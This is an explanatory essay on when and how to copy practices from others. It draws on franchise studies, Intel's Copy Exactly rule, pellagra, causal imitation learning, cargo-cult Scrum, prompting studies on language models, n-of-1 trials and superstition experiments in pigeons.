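Winter and colleagues (2012), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, asked whether individual outlets also do better when they follow the template. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* describes an earlier version of the study, which covered nearly 2,500 American outlets of a franchise that sold business services. Headquarters recommended 12 products and the share of sales each should bring in, from 36% for the first to 2% for the last. Outlets were about twice as likely to close if their sales departed substantially from this mix, or if they sold a lot of products that weren't on the list.

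Only 111 of the outlets, between 4% and 5%, closed during the ten years of the study. Even at double that rate, more than nine in ten would have stayed open. The researchers had no data on profits, and some departures from the template may have paid well for the owners who survived them. An owner whose shop is already failing may also start to sell odd products in desperation. The researchers allowed for each outlet's past growth, which should remove part of this problem, but an owner can foresee trouble before it affects sales.

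### The same paint in every factory

Intel, the chip maker, has gone further than any of these franchises with a rule it calls "Copy Exactly!". In a talk transcribed in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), one of Intel's leaders recalls that the 21 people at a meeting asked whether they could vote on the idea. The leader said they could, but that the leader would have 22 votes. Every Intel factory then got the same equipment, recipes, air conditioning, floor tiles and paint. The rule greatly frustrated many of the staff because they wanted to adjust their own plant.

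Intel's engineers used to treat moving a process from a development line to a factory as a chance to improve it. As the parts of a chip shrank, tiny differences began to matter, and the length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect. Nobody could list in advance everything that might matter, so Intel told its engineers to copy whatever might affect the process unless copying was impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit.

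Using the same paint as the original factory is reasonable, even if it sounds absurd, because the new factory needs paint anyway and the same paint costs about as much as any other. A step that costs nothing extra is worth keeping if there is any chance it is essential.

An exact copy is also easier to repair. When one new factory had a subtle fault in the metal lines on its chips, engineers only had to check the few places where it differed from the original. Within a week they found that someone had mistyped a recipe. If they had made 30 deliberate changes, they would have had 30 possible causes to check, and 435 possible pairs if two changes together had caused the fault. Szulanski and Jensen make the same point about franchises, that a working original helps the copier diagnose problems, and changing the practice before the copy is running loses that benefit.

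According to Intel's *Manufacturing Capital*, the company transfers each new process identically to its factories, which then improve it together with the development plant. Intel's factories started up faster and with fewer faults under this copying rule, but the company changed a great deal else over the same years, and nobody built a factory with different tiles to test whether the tiles mattered.

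### Keeping features that look superficial

The programmer Edward Yang gives similar advice for experiments in his blog post *On cargo culting and hacking*. He thinks that when people don't know what is going on, the safest approach is to keep as many superficial features as possible, in case one has a hidden connection to what they are studying. He adds that knowing when to do this takes experience, because novices tend to ignore conditions that should stay the same.

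One of his readers objected that people who copy everything may credit the wrong part for the result, and that others will then repeat the claim until nobody can tell it from a fact. The new baker can avoid this danger by stirring in the old baker's direction without telling her own apprentice that the direction makes the bread rise.

### Copying something that already works

In all the cases that favour close copying, somebody had a working original. Sutton and Rao (2014), in *Scaling Up Excellence*, describe two attempts at copying by Rank Xerox, the European arm of the copier company. It first took complete methods that worked in one country, such as a Swiss way of selling colour copiers, and transferred them to others, which cost about $1 million and saved about $200 million. Its delighted executives then built a new sales process from the best practices of several different companies.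 This process had no working original that anyone could go and look at, and it never worked anywhere.

A baker who copied her flour from one famous bakery, her resting time from another and her oven temperature from a third would be in the same position. Each choice might come from an excellent loaf, but nobody would have baked a loaf that combined all three.

Sutton and Rao recommend starting with a complete model that works elsewhere, then changing the parts that don't work. Howard Schultz, who later built Starbucks, did this with his first coffee bars in Seattle. He copied Italian espresso bars down to the opera music and the lack of seats, and when customers complained, he added chairs and played jazz. Szulanski and Winter (2002), in *Getting It Right the Second Time*, likewise advise companies to copy exactly and change things only once the copy is running.

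The case for careful copying applies only to practices that work, and even those can fail in different surroundings. The franchise studies compared closer and looser copies of businesses that had already succeeded, so they don't show whether to copy a business that merely looks successful. Until the old baker retires, the new baker can watch him make the loaf and then taste it, and she should do so before she learns the ten steps.

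## Checking whether the practice will work in a new setting

Suppose the new baker learns all ten steps of the old baker's rye loaf, makes it well in his kitchen for a year, and then opens her own shop in a warmer town. She follows the method exactly, but the loaves come out flat.

The old baker worked in a cellar, which kept the dough cool, but he never mentioned the cellar because he didn't think of it as part of the method. He also told her to let the dough rise for four hours, but he watched it himself and cut the time short on warm days. She copied the four hours because she could read the clock and didn't know what he was looking for in the dough.

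A practice that works in one setting can fail in another because the new setting lacks something the practice depended on, or because the original user was responding to information that the copier doesn't have.

### Maize without its processing

Many peoples of the Americas treated maize with an alkaline solution, such as water mixed with mineral lime, before eating it. They couldn't have known that this protected them from a vitamin deficiency. *Tryptophan Metabolism*, a review of the chemistry, explains that the niacin (vitamin B3) in maize is in a bound form that people can't digest. The alkali releases some of it, between 8% and 65% in tests cited in *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe*.

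Europeans took maize home without the treatment. Some people who lived mostly on it then developed pellagra, which inflames the skin, causes diarrhoea and dementia, and can kill. The Spanish doctor Gaspar Casal first described the disease in 1735, according to *Pellagrous encephalopathy presenting as alcohol withdrawal delirium*, and it later spread as far as Romania and Turkey. Italy still had 22 special hospitals for it when *Pellagra* (1909), a short medical report, described new cases in the American South.

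*Pellagra*, a German-language history of the disease, reports about 3 million cases and 100,000 deaths in the United States by 1940. It also reports 30,000 cases in South Carolina in 1912 alone, with a death rate of 40%. That rate is hard to reconcile with the totals, which imply that only about 3% of patients died. Perhaps doctors in 1912 mostly reported people who were already very ill.

Many people suspected a poison in the maize, a natural guess because they could examine the maize but not a cooking step that had never reached them. Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service noticed that residents of orphanages and mental hospitals got pellagra while the staff stayed healthy. He had two orphanages and an old people's home replace their maize diet with meat, milk and vegetables. The sick recovered, and nobody else fell ill. *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* credits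 his experiments with showing by 1915 that the disease came from something missing in the diet. Researchers took another two decades to identify the missing nutrient as niacin.

Untreated maize didn't harm everyone. The body can also make niacin from tryptophan, which meat and milk supply, so pellagra appears only in people whose diets lack both nutrients. A landowner who ate maize alongside his usual meat would have found it harmless. He could have recommended it in good faith to tenants who had little else to eat, and it might have made them ill. A successful trial in a new country is good evidence only for people who live much as the participants did.

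Cooks in the Americas also used the treatment because it loosens the hulls and makes a dough that holds together. European millers could already grind grain dry, so the step would have looked unnecessary to them, as the long rest in manioc processing might to a visitor. The United States later almost eliminated pellagra by adding niacin to flour and cereals, which shows that a copier can sometimes supply what a missing step provided without restoring the step itself.

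### A doctor who sees more than the copier

Suppose a doctor has 100 patients, half with one illness and half with another. A red pill cures only the first illness and a blue pill only the second. The doctor can tell the illnesses apart, so she gives everyone the right pill and cures all 100.

A copier who can't tell the two kinds of patients apart sees only that she gives each pill half the time. He does the same, choosing at random. Of the 50 patients who need the red pill, 25 get it, and so do 25 of the 50 who need the blue one, so he cures 50 of the 100. Watching her treat another thousand patients would only make him surer that she uses each pill half the time.

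If 80% of patients needed the red pill, handing out pills at random in the doctor's proportions would cure 68% of all patients (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Giving everybody the red pill would cure 80%, though it would look much less like what the doctor does.

The copier needs to see what the doctor sees, but not to understand it. If she tells him that she gives the red pill to patients with yellow eyes, he can cure everyone without knowing how yellow eyes relate to the illness. An imperfect clue also helps. If 90% of the patients who need the red pill have a fever, and only 10% of the others do, he can go by the fever and cure 90% of all patients.

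Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when this kind of copying is certain to succeed. Their copier knows which things influence which, but never sees how well the expert's actions turn out. It can match the expert's average result by doing what the expert does in each situation it can recognise, as long as what it sees accounts for every link between the expert's choice and the result except the choice's own effect. Otherwise, knowing what influences what isn't enough to guarantee a match, though detailed figures on the expert's behaviour sometimes make one possible.

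Someone copying the doctor fails this test because the illness, which the copier can't see, affects both the doctor's choice of pill and the patient's recovery. Hidden information is harmless if it affects only the choice. If both pills cured both illnesses and the doctor picked the brand whose salesman had visited most recently, the copier wouldn't need to know about the salesman.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of learning to drive from drone films of a motorway. Drivers respond to the tail lights of the car ahead, which the drone doesn't record. In a simple numerical version, the driver always does the right thing, while a copier who perfectly reproduces the driving the drone recorded does the right thing half the time. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to a series of actions and uses the example of car horns, which a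 silent recording misses.

These results assume that the copier acts under the same conditions as the expert. If the copier moves to another country, the pills must also work on the illnesses there.

### Picking up the wrong cue

Seeing more of what the expert sees can also make copying worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive by imitating people, using pictures of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program can predict the driver's braking very well from the light alone. But when the program drives, the light stays off until the program brakes, so the program may never brake for a pedestrian. A program that can't see the dashboard has to rely on the road, and drives better. An apprentice would make the same mistake if she noticed that the old baker always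 wears oven gloves when he takes out the bread, and left her own loaves in the oven because she wasn't wearing gloves.

De Haan and colleagues tested this with simple computer games by adding an on-screen indicator of the player's previous move. Programs given the indicator still predicted the expert's moves almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to play as well as programs without it, or never did. In an earlier driving experiment by other researchers, programs given the car's recent path predicted the human driver's actions better than programs without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

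So a copier can predict an expert's every move in familiar situations without having identified what the expert responds to. De Haan and colleagues addressed this by training a program that could ignore any chosen part of its input. They then either tried out versions that ignored different parts, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagreed. The new baker could likewise ask the old baker a question he can answer without being able to explain anything about dough: "If the dough had doubled after three hours, would you still wait for the fourth?"

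An expert can't reveal an influence he doesn't know about. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) therefore distinguishes between influences that the expert can see but the imitator can't, and influences that neither can see. The old baker could tell her how he judges the dough, but if he has never noticed that his oven thermometer reads low on cold mornings, she can't learn it by asking him.

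The problem of wrong cues remains unsolved for machines. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent robot programs that based their actions on the camera's position and ignored their instructions. Each case has needed its own remedy, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one also works for another. In the case the paper analyses, more demonstrations would not help, because following the wrong cue reproduces the demonstrations exactly. Some researchers instead attribute such failures to the copier's own actions, which lead to situations the expert never faced, as when an apprentice baker who has only watched good dough spoils a batch.

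### Governments that copy the form of other governments

In development policy, copying the outward form of a working institution without its function is called "isomorphic mimicry". Public Finance Focus' *Development* (2012) traces the idea to biology, where an edible butterfly may escape being eaten because it looks like one that birds avoid. Sociologists later applied it to organisations. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use it to explain how poor countries and their donors can spend decades on reform and gain so little ability to govern. They argue that governments adopt the structures of working states, which hides that their own states don't work.

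For example, a government might copy another country's law on public contracts. In the original country, companies complain when they lose a contract unfairly, judges hear the complaints, and officials who break the law lose their jobs. Copying the law doesn't reproduce any of this, so the law may not change who gets contracts.

The government may benefit from its law, as the butterfly does from its disguise. If it passed the law because donors required one, and the money then arrived, it got what it wanted. It was the donors who made a mistake, by paying for a law when they wanted honest contracts. In that case, explaining to the officials how contract law works wouldn't help, but paying for fairer contracts might. The explanation would be more useful to officials who sincerely expected the law to work.

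Pritchett and colleagues also describe "premature load bearing", in which expecting far too much of a new system undermines local learning and political support. A new tax office might manage to tax the 50 largest companies in its first year and gradually take on more. If it has to tax every market stall from the start, it may collapse, and people may conclude that such offices can't work there.

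Pritchett and colleagues show how unrealistic the usual expectations are by estimating that Haiti or Liberia would need many decades to reach India's moderate level of capability and millennia to reach Singapore's. These estimates assume that past rates of change will continue, and they become very unreliable when the rate is close to zero. For example, a gap of 5 points takes 1,000 years to close at 0.005 points a year, but about 330 years at 0.015. The estimates still support the narrower claim that a three-year project is unlikely to close the gap.

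### Software teams with the meetings but not the method

Programmers often accuse each other of cargo culting, but few researchers have watched for it in a workplace. Havstorm, Karlsson and Hedström studied three teams in Sweden that wrote software for industrial machines (*Uncovering Situations of Cargo Cult Behavior in Agile Software Development Method Use*). Havstorm observed the teams for about 800 hours over three years and interviewed nine of the developers.

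The company had adopted Scrum, a popular way of organising software work in short cycles. Each team met for 15 minutes each day to share progress, identify obstacles and decide what to focus on. The researchers identified 250 recurring actions connected with these meetings and judged that 63 departed from the company's own goals.

Several of these departures seem to come from parts of Scrum that the company had left out. Developers were supposed to choose their next task from a list in order of priority, but one team member reported asking the manager instead because nobody had put the list in order. The company had copied the meeting but kept its older habit of waiting for instructions. Teams cancelled the meeting when the manager was away, although it didn't require a manager. Another member valued the meetings for "daily contact with our team manager" but didn't find them very interesting.

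However, the 63 departures aren't a reliable count of mistakes. They include cases where developers started solving a colleague's problem when they were only supposed to report it, and where teams dropped the short cycles because managers wanted a release finished. Either might have been the best thing to do that day. The researchers compared what people did with the stated aims of the meeting, not with the quality of the software. A team that held perfect Scrum meetings for years without asking whether they helped would have had no departures, but it might still be cargo culting in the sense used here.

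The study also covers only one company, and it doesn't claim that its findings apply elsewhere. In *Agile software development method cargo cult*, Havstorm, Karlsson and Gao (2025) continue the work by designing a tool for this kind of analysis.

### Tips and threats for language models

A setting can also change while the copier stays in the same place. People who use language models such as ChatGPT share advice about how to word prompts, such as offering the model a tip, threatening it, or telling it that it is an expert. Companies replace these models so often that the advice can be out of date before anyone has tested it properly.

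*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) cites early support for some of the advice, in studies from 2023 and 2024 where emotional appeals improved models' answers. But a tip works on a waiter because he wants money, and a model never receives the tip it is offered. If the offer improves the model's answers at all, it must do so for another reason, perhaps because payment and careful work often appear together in its training text.

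*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the Wharton business school that compared polite requests with commands. The researchers gave two OpenAI models 198 difficult science questions and asked each question 100 times in each wording. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

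One wording beat the other by 61 percentage points on one question and lost by 63 on another, but these differences mostly cancelled out across all the questions. The researchers also counted the questions that a model got right in most of its 100 attempts. By that measure, "Please" scored 6.6 points higher with the smaller model and 4 points lower with the larger one, though the 4-point difference could easily be chance.

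This helps explain how such advice spreads. Someone who tries "Please" on a single question may see a repeatable improvement and report it honestly, yet be wrong about nearly every other question. The researchers couldn't tell why a question did better with one wording or the other, so someone copying the advice can't tell which questions it will work on.

A later study, *Mind Your Tone* (2025), tested 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. Accuracy was 84.8% with very rude prompts, four points higher than with very polite ones, according to Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*. That difference amounts to two questions. If the effect of tone typically varies by 20 points from one question to another, the average effect would typically shift by about 3 points on a different set of 50, so a new set could remove most of the advantage.

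Two studies from 2026 tested offers of money. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) promised 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic payment for correct answers on eight tasks, such as sums and small sudokus. The promise had no detectable effect. It couldn't have improved the models' scores on the sums, which they already got all right, but they solved only a quarter of the sudokus and so had plenty of room to improve.

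Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, told five models that success would earn them $1,000, or threatened them with punishment. The models then rated their own motivation higher, but their work didn't consistently improve. Telling them that a task was meaningless or that effort would make no difference reliably made their work worse. Wording can therefore matter even if bribes don't help, and a model's rating of its own motivation is poor evidence that a bribe has worked.

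*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that telling six models they were experts made them less accurate on multiple-choice questions of fact, although it helped with some other goals.

Better-founded techniques can also stop working. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested older and newer models on 218 programming tasks, with and without aids such as worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The aids helped the newer OpenAI model less than they helped its predecessor, and sometimes made its results worse. Some of them still helped the newer Qwen model, from a different family, a good deal. A likely reason is that the newer OpenAI model had already learned the behavior the aids were meant to produce. All six models were old when the study came out, so it is better evidence that such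 advice goes out of date than of what works now.

Programmers are copying a newer practice of giving instruction files to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit code. The companies that make the agents recommend these files, and more than 60,000 public software projects include one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by about 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance, and files written by the agents lowered it by about 2. Using such files raised the cost by over 20% on average.

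Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable change in correctness in 288 runs, but could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. A gain of two or three points would fit both studies. Khatri found that the agents failed because they wrote the code badly, not because they lacked information about the project, so a context file could do little to help. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend a short file for unusual rules that the agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

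### What to ask before copying across settings

The new baker could have avoided some of her flat loaves by asking better questions about the old baker's kitchen. If she asked only for the steps, he would describe what he thinks of as the method, but he might have mentioned the cellar if she had asked, "What would you miss if you had to bake somewhere else?" Suppliers, customers and colleagues can be supporting parts too. If his regulars expect a dense, sour loaf, his success depends partly on them.

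She should also ask when he last did something differently and what he had noticed that day. If he remembers shortening the rise during a hot week, she has learned that the four hours are only an average. If he says he never changes anything, she can check by writing down the times and the weather for a month.

Then she should find out whether the method worked for other people who took it elsewhere. If she starts out thinking that every success rate across shops, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely, then one shop where it worked makes the chance that it will work in the next about 67%. If it worked in nine out of ten shops, the chance is 83%, provided her shop is no more unusual than theirs. Twenty good years in the old baker's cellar still count as only one shop, because the cellar was cool the whole time.

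Her shop will differ from his in hundreds of ways, and she can't investigate them all. But she knows that dough rises faster in warmth, so she should consider whether her room is warmer and can ignore the colour of the walls. She should also check whether something in her shop already does what one of his steps does. If her flour arrives warm from the mill, warming it again may do nothing or spoil the dough.

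Finally, she should consider who would be harmed if a missing part mattered, and how soon she would find out. She would see a flat loaf the same day, but pellagra took much longer to appear. If the old baker can spend a morning in her shop, she should invite him. He may notice at once that her room is too warm, even though he never thought about how cool his own was.

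## Trying the practice and deciding when to stop

When the new baker runs out of questions to ask, she has to try a practice in her own shop. Her cousin, who bakes abroad, mashes boiled potatoes into his dough. He says the bread stays fresh longer, but he doesn't know why. Preparing the potatoes would take her 2 hours a week. If they kept her bread fresh for an extra day, she could bake less often and save 10 hours a week. Her flour and oven are very different from his, so she gives the potatoes a 10% chance of working.

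If she commits to 20 weeks of potatoes whatever happens, she will spend 40 hours on them for a 10% chance of saving 200 hours. On average she loses 20 hours, so by the one-off rule she shouldn't start.

But she could also try the potatoes for one week and carry on only if they work. If a week is long enough to tell, she spends 2 hours on the trial and gets back 1 on average (10% of 10), for an average loss of 1 hour. She also has a 10% chance of carrying on for 19 more weeks and gaining 8 hours in each, or 152 in all. That chance adds 15.2 hours on average, so the whole plan gains 14.2. Being able to stop lowers her break-even probability from 20% to just over 1%.

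Real trials are rarely so clear. Suppose hers gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether or not the potatoes work. There is an 8% chance that they work and she carries on, which adds 12.2 hours to her expected gain. There is an 18% chance that they don't work and she carries on, wasting 38 hours, which reduces the expected gain by 6.8. After subtracting the hour she loses on average in the first week, she is still about 4.3 hours ahead. She can do better by testing again after a good first week and stopping if the second week goes badly.

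| Plan | Average result |
|---|---|
| 20 weeks regardless | −20 hours |
| One-week trial, always right | +14.2 hours |
| One-week trial, wrong one time in five | +4.3 hours |
| The same trial, with a second week to confirm a good result | +7.2 hours |

The last figure is correct only if the results from the two weeks aren't misleading for the same reason, such as a damp spell that keeps all her bread soft.

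She gains this much only if stopping costs her little. If she first had to buy a steamer that cost 20 hours' earnings and that she couldn't resell, even the perfect trial would lose her 5.8 hours on average, so she should try to borrow one. She also has to be willing to stop, because if she would find an excuse to carry on after a bad week, she has in effect committed to all 20 weeks.

### When trying it tells her nothing

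Some harms, such as those from badly prepared manioc, appear long after any sensible trial would end. Being free to stop then helps little, because people learn too late that they should have stopped.

Other trials fail because the result varies too much from day to day, as bread sales do. Some problems go away on their own, as many illnesses do after a diviner's sacrifice. People also tend to try something new when things are at their worst, so a baker who changes her routine after the worst week of the year will probably have a better week next, whatever she changed.

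To avoid giving a practice credit for this, people need to know how often things go well without it, and many never ask. The Yi villagers, for example, thought fairly well of a diviner who correctly predicted the sex of half of unborn babies. Hong (2022), in *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies*, also asked them how many babies out of 100 a person without this ability would get right by guessing. Fewer than 15% said 50, and most gave a much lower number. Villagers who underestimate guessing this much have good reason to be impressed by a diviner who is right half the time.

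Trying many practices creates another problem, which Hong found in the history of rainmaking in China. People judged each method separately, and with so many methods in use, some were bound to build up a good record by luck. Similarly, if the new baker tries 20 useless habits for five mornings each, and any morning has an even chance of going better than usual, there is a 47% chance that at least one habit will have five good mornings out of five. She should test that habit again before believing in it.

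### A trial with one patient

Doctors often give a patient a drug and wait to see whether it helps. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) explains how this can mislead them. A drug that does nothing may seem to work because the illness was passing anyway, or because the patient reports an improvement to please the doctor. A good drug may seem useless because the patient stays the same, when without it he would have got worse.

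In 1676 the surgeon Richard Wiseman described a patient with swollen legs who could walk again after wearing laced stockings. Somebody then persuaded the man that the stockings might harm him. He took them off, his legs swelled up, and he went back to bed with ulcers. Wiseman waited six weeks for the ulcers to heal, then put the stockings back on, and the man recovered. The relapse and second recovery are much better evidence that the stockings worked than the first recovery alone. In 1800 the physician John Haygarth controlled for patients' expectations by comparing the metal rods people used against rheumatism with matching wooden ones. He concluded that the rods worked through the patients' imagination.

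A team at McMaster University in Canada combined these two ideas in 1986. Their patient was a 65-year-old man whose asthma remained uncontrolled although he was taking four medicines, including theophylline, a drug that opens the airways. The team gave him theophylline for one period and an identical-looking placebo for another, in random order, and then repeated the process. Neither he nor his doctor knew which he was taking, and he kept a diary of his symptoms.

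The patient ended the trial early, after the second pair of periods, because the difference was obvious to him and showed in his diary. When the team checked which treatment he had taken in each period, they found that his symptoms had been much worse on theophylline. He stopped taking it, and his asthma stayed under better control even on a lower dose of steroids. "We found out the therapy we were giving the patient was killing him," one of the doctors, Guyatt, told the medical magazine Proto (2021).

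With only two pairs, a drug that did nothing would look worse than the placebo in both one time in four. The size of the difference makes luck less likely here. So does the man's lasting improvement afterwards, though by then he knew he was off the drug.

The McMaster team then ran 57 such trials in two years. They got a definite answer for 88% of the patients, and 39% of the doctors changed their plans as a result. A trial can also keep a patient on a useful treatment. Mirza and colleagues mention seven people who suspected that statins, which lower cholesterol, were giving them muscle pain. Trials of this kind found no symptoms caused by the drug, so the patients could keep taking it.

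Even so, it isn't clear that patients end up healthier. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) looked for studies comparing patients who had an n-of-1 trial with patients who had ordinary care. It found 12, eight with published results. Only one showed a clear benefit on its main measure, and it had not really assigned its patients at random. Most of the studies were too small to detect a modest benefit. Another possible reason for the weak results is that people don't always act on what they learn. A year after trials run by an Australian service, treatment still matched the result in about 70% of cases of attention deficit disorder, but only 32% of cases of nerve pain.

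The method suits a stable, lasting condition, a treatment that starts and stops working quickly, and a measurable result. Theophylline is a suitable treatment, but surgery isn't, because nobody can undo it for two weeks to see what changes.

### How to test the potatoes

Adding potatoes to dough is a practice very well suited to a trial. On each of ten baking days, the new baker can put potatoes in half the dough, keep one loaf of each kind for two days, and then ask her assistant which is fresher. She shouldn't tell him which loaf is which, or which one she hopes he'll pick.

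Before she starts, she should write down what she expects and when she will stop. She might decide to keep the potatoes if her assistant picks the potato loaf at least eight times out of ten, and to drop them otherwise. If the potatoes make no difference, they will pass by luck only 5.5% of the time. If they work well enough for him to pick the potato loaf nine times in ten, they will pass 93% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise her estimate of the chance that they work from 10% to about 65%.

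She needs to write the rule down because she could easily talk herself into a different one. If she checked the score every day and declared success as soon as the potato loaf was two ahead, useless potatoes would pass within the ten days 55% of the time. The asthma patient also stopped when he felt sure, which is another reason to give weight to how he did afterwards.

Some practices can't be tried on just half the dough. If her cousin had told her to light the oven an hour earlier, she could toss a coin each Monday to decide whether to do it that week. Without the coin, she might unconsciously choose quiet weeks for the new routine. For a change she can't reverse, such as a new oven floor, she could compare her bread with that of a baker who kept the old kind. This is weaker evidence because the two shops will differ in other ways, but it is stronger if she also knows how their bread compared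 before the change.

Once the potatoes have passed the comparison, she can remove steps one at a time, as with the rye loaf. Her cousin boils them in their skins, mashes them with a wooden spoon and leaves them to cool under a cloth. She should begin by peeling the potatoes before boiling them, then repeat the comparison, using his full method for the other half of the dough.

All this takes attention, which would be wasted on some habits. Someone who always points the handle of a mixing bowl at the door, for example, can just stop doing it without a ten-day trial.

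### Pigeons that seemed to perform rituals

People who never compare results with and without a habit can pick up a useless one without being taught it. In the best-known demonstration, described in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage one at a time and set a timer to deliver food every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight soon developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

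Skinner argued that each bird happened to be doing something when food first arrived, and so did it again. That made it more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food came, which strengthened the habit. He fed one bird only once a minute, and it took to hopping from side to side. After he stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it mostly stopped. He compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists his arm after letting go of the ball.

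Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded the behavior of six pigeons second by second. Some got food on a timer, and some had to peck a key for it. Just after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped or pecked the floor. As the next meal approached, nearly all of them came to peck at the wall near the food. The pattern was much the same whether or not the food depended on pecking. The circling and flapping hardly ever coincided with food, so accidental rewards can't easily explain them.

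*Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews the research that followed. In nine experiments, Timberlake and Lucas found that the pigeons behaved surprisingly alike, walking away from the food after eating and then coming back to step and bob beside it. They thought the birds were compressing their normal search for seeds. Doves did something similar, while chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, as wild ones do when they look for food. In other studies, researchers trained pigeons to peck a key for food and then delivered the food on a timer, whether or not they pecked. Many of the birds nearly stopped pecking, although accidental rewards should have kept them doing it.

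Skinner did not change his mind. In a later passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he was "quite sure" of what he had seen and had repeated it many times, often in front of an audience. He may well have been right about what the birds did, since Staddon and Simmelhag also saw the early movements vary from one bird to another. His account of the cause is weaker, because he published measurements for only one bird and never tested his explanation against a rival.

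Pigeons may also be better judges of cause than he suggested. According to Inside Science, the psychologist Peter Killeen showed in 1977 that pigeons could tell about as well as people whether they had caused an event or it had happened at random. People don't fall into rituals very readily either. When a researcher named Ono gave 20 students three levers that had no effect on their rewards, only three students developed a consistent routine.

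So a useless routine doesn't have to begin with a lucky coincidence or a mistaken belief. A baker who paces while the oven heats may just be restless. But if she always paces, she will never see the oven heat up without her pacing, and she could come to believe that pacing helps.

### When it pays to act on a false alarm

An animal that often mistakes a coincidence for a cause can still do better than one that never does. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko published a model of this in 2009. Inside Science explains it with the example of a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it is a cat.

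Suppose one rustle in 20 is a cat. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying put when there is a cat does harm equal to 100 units. A mouse that always runs loses 1 unit per rustle, and a mouse that never runs loses 5 on average. Always running is the better policy, even though the mouse will be wrong 19 times out of 20.

The mouse may even be better off running from a sound that never means a cat. If wind in the leaves sounds just like a rustle in the grass and is three times as common, only one sound in 80 is a cat. The mouse then loses an average of 1.25 units by ignoring a sound, which is still more than the 1 unit it loses by running.

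Natural selection can produce behaviour that follows the same break-even rule the baker uses. A sound policy can therefore lead to useless behaviour, but the result depends on the figures. If the loss from running were 2 units, the mouse that couldn't tell the sounds apart should stay where it is. The mouse also can't safely wait to find out what made the noise. The new baker can usually wait and find out whether a practice is useful, so she has less excuse for keeping a useless one all her life.

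### Why inherited theories survive testing

Useless habits seem to last longer when people learn them from someone else. In the experiment *Behavior and illusions*, people who learned alone kept up a useless behaviour only briefly or did it less and less. In groups where the first people learned from someone the researchers had planted, and newcomers then learned from those already taking part, the behaviour persisted as people were replaced. The sessions were short, so those who learned from others might also have dropped it if they had continued for longer.

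In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (2025), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues examined whether people get rid of a bad inherited idea when they can test it easily and earn money for getting it right. They used the wheel from their 2019 experiment, which has four weights that slide along its spokes. They recruited 200 people in Lille and randomly divided them into five groups of 40.

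Everyone first chose an arrangement of the weights and wrote down a theory of what makes the wheel fast. Four groups then read a theory by a participant in the earlier experiment, while the control group read nothing. One group got a correct theory, that all the weights should be close to the axle except the top one, which should be a bit further out. Two groups each got half of the truth, one that the weights should be close to the axle and the other that the top and right weights should be further out than the others. The fourth group got a misleading theory, that the horizontal weights should be closer to the axle than the vertical ones.

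People then had five trials, and after each one they saw exactly how fast their wheel had gone and how much they had earned. Finally, they chose an arrangement for triple pay and wrote their theory again, for up to another euro if it was right.

| Theory received | Gave it after testing | Controls who gave the same theory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 0% |
| Weights close to the axle | 63% | 43% |
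| Top and right weights further out | 45% | 18% |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% |

The second difference might be chance, but the other three are too large for that. Twelve of the 40 people who had read the misleading theory still gave it at the end. Only one of the 40 controls had thought of it before anyone had seen the wheel roll, so the twelve didn't give it just because it was an obvious idea.

With triple pay at stake on the last wheel, 40% of those who had read the misleading theory built one that fitted it, compared with 13% of controls. This suggests they didn't repeat the theory only because they had to write something.

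They had also kept experimenting, as people in every group tried nearly five different wheels in five trials. The theory changed which wheels they tried. Those with the misleading theory built about twice as many balanced wheels as unbalanced ones, mostly with the horizontal weights further in. Those with the correct theory built about three unbalanced wheels for every balanced one.

The people with the misleading theory also built faster wheels over time, improving by about €0.13 per trial, against €0.18 in the group with the correct theory. Nearly every wheel they built fit their theory, so they could easily credit it for the improvement. Swapping the horizontal and vertical distances on a balanced wheel would have exposed the error in one trial, because the wheel would have rolled about as fast as before. The new baker would make the same mistake if she tried ten ways of mashing potatoes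 and never baked a loaf without them.

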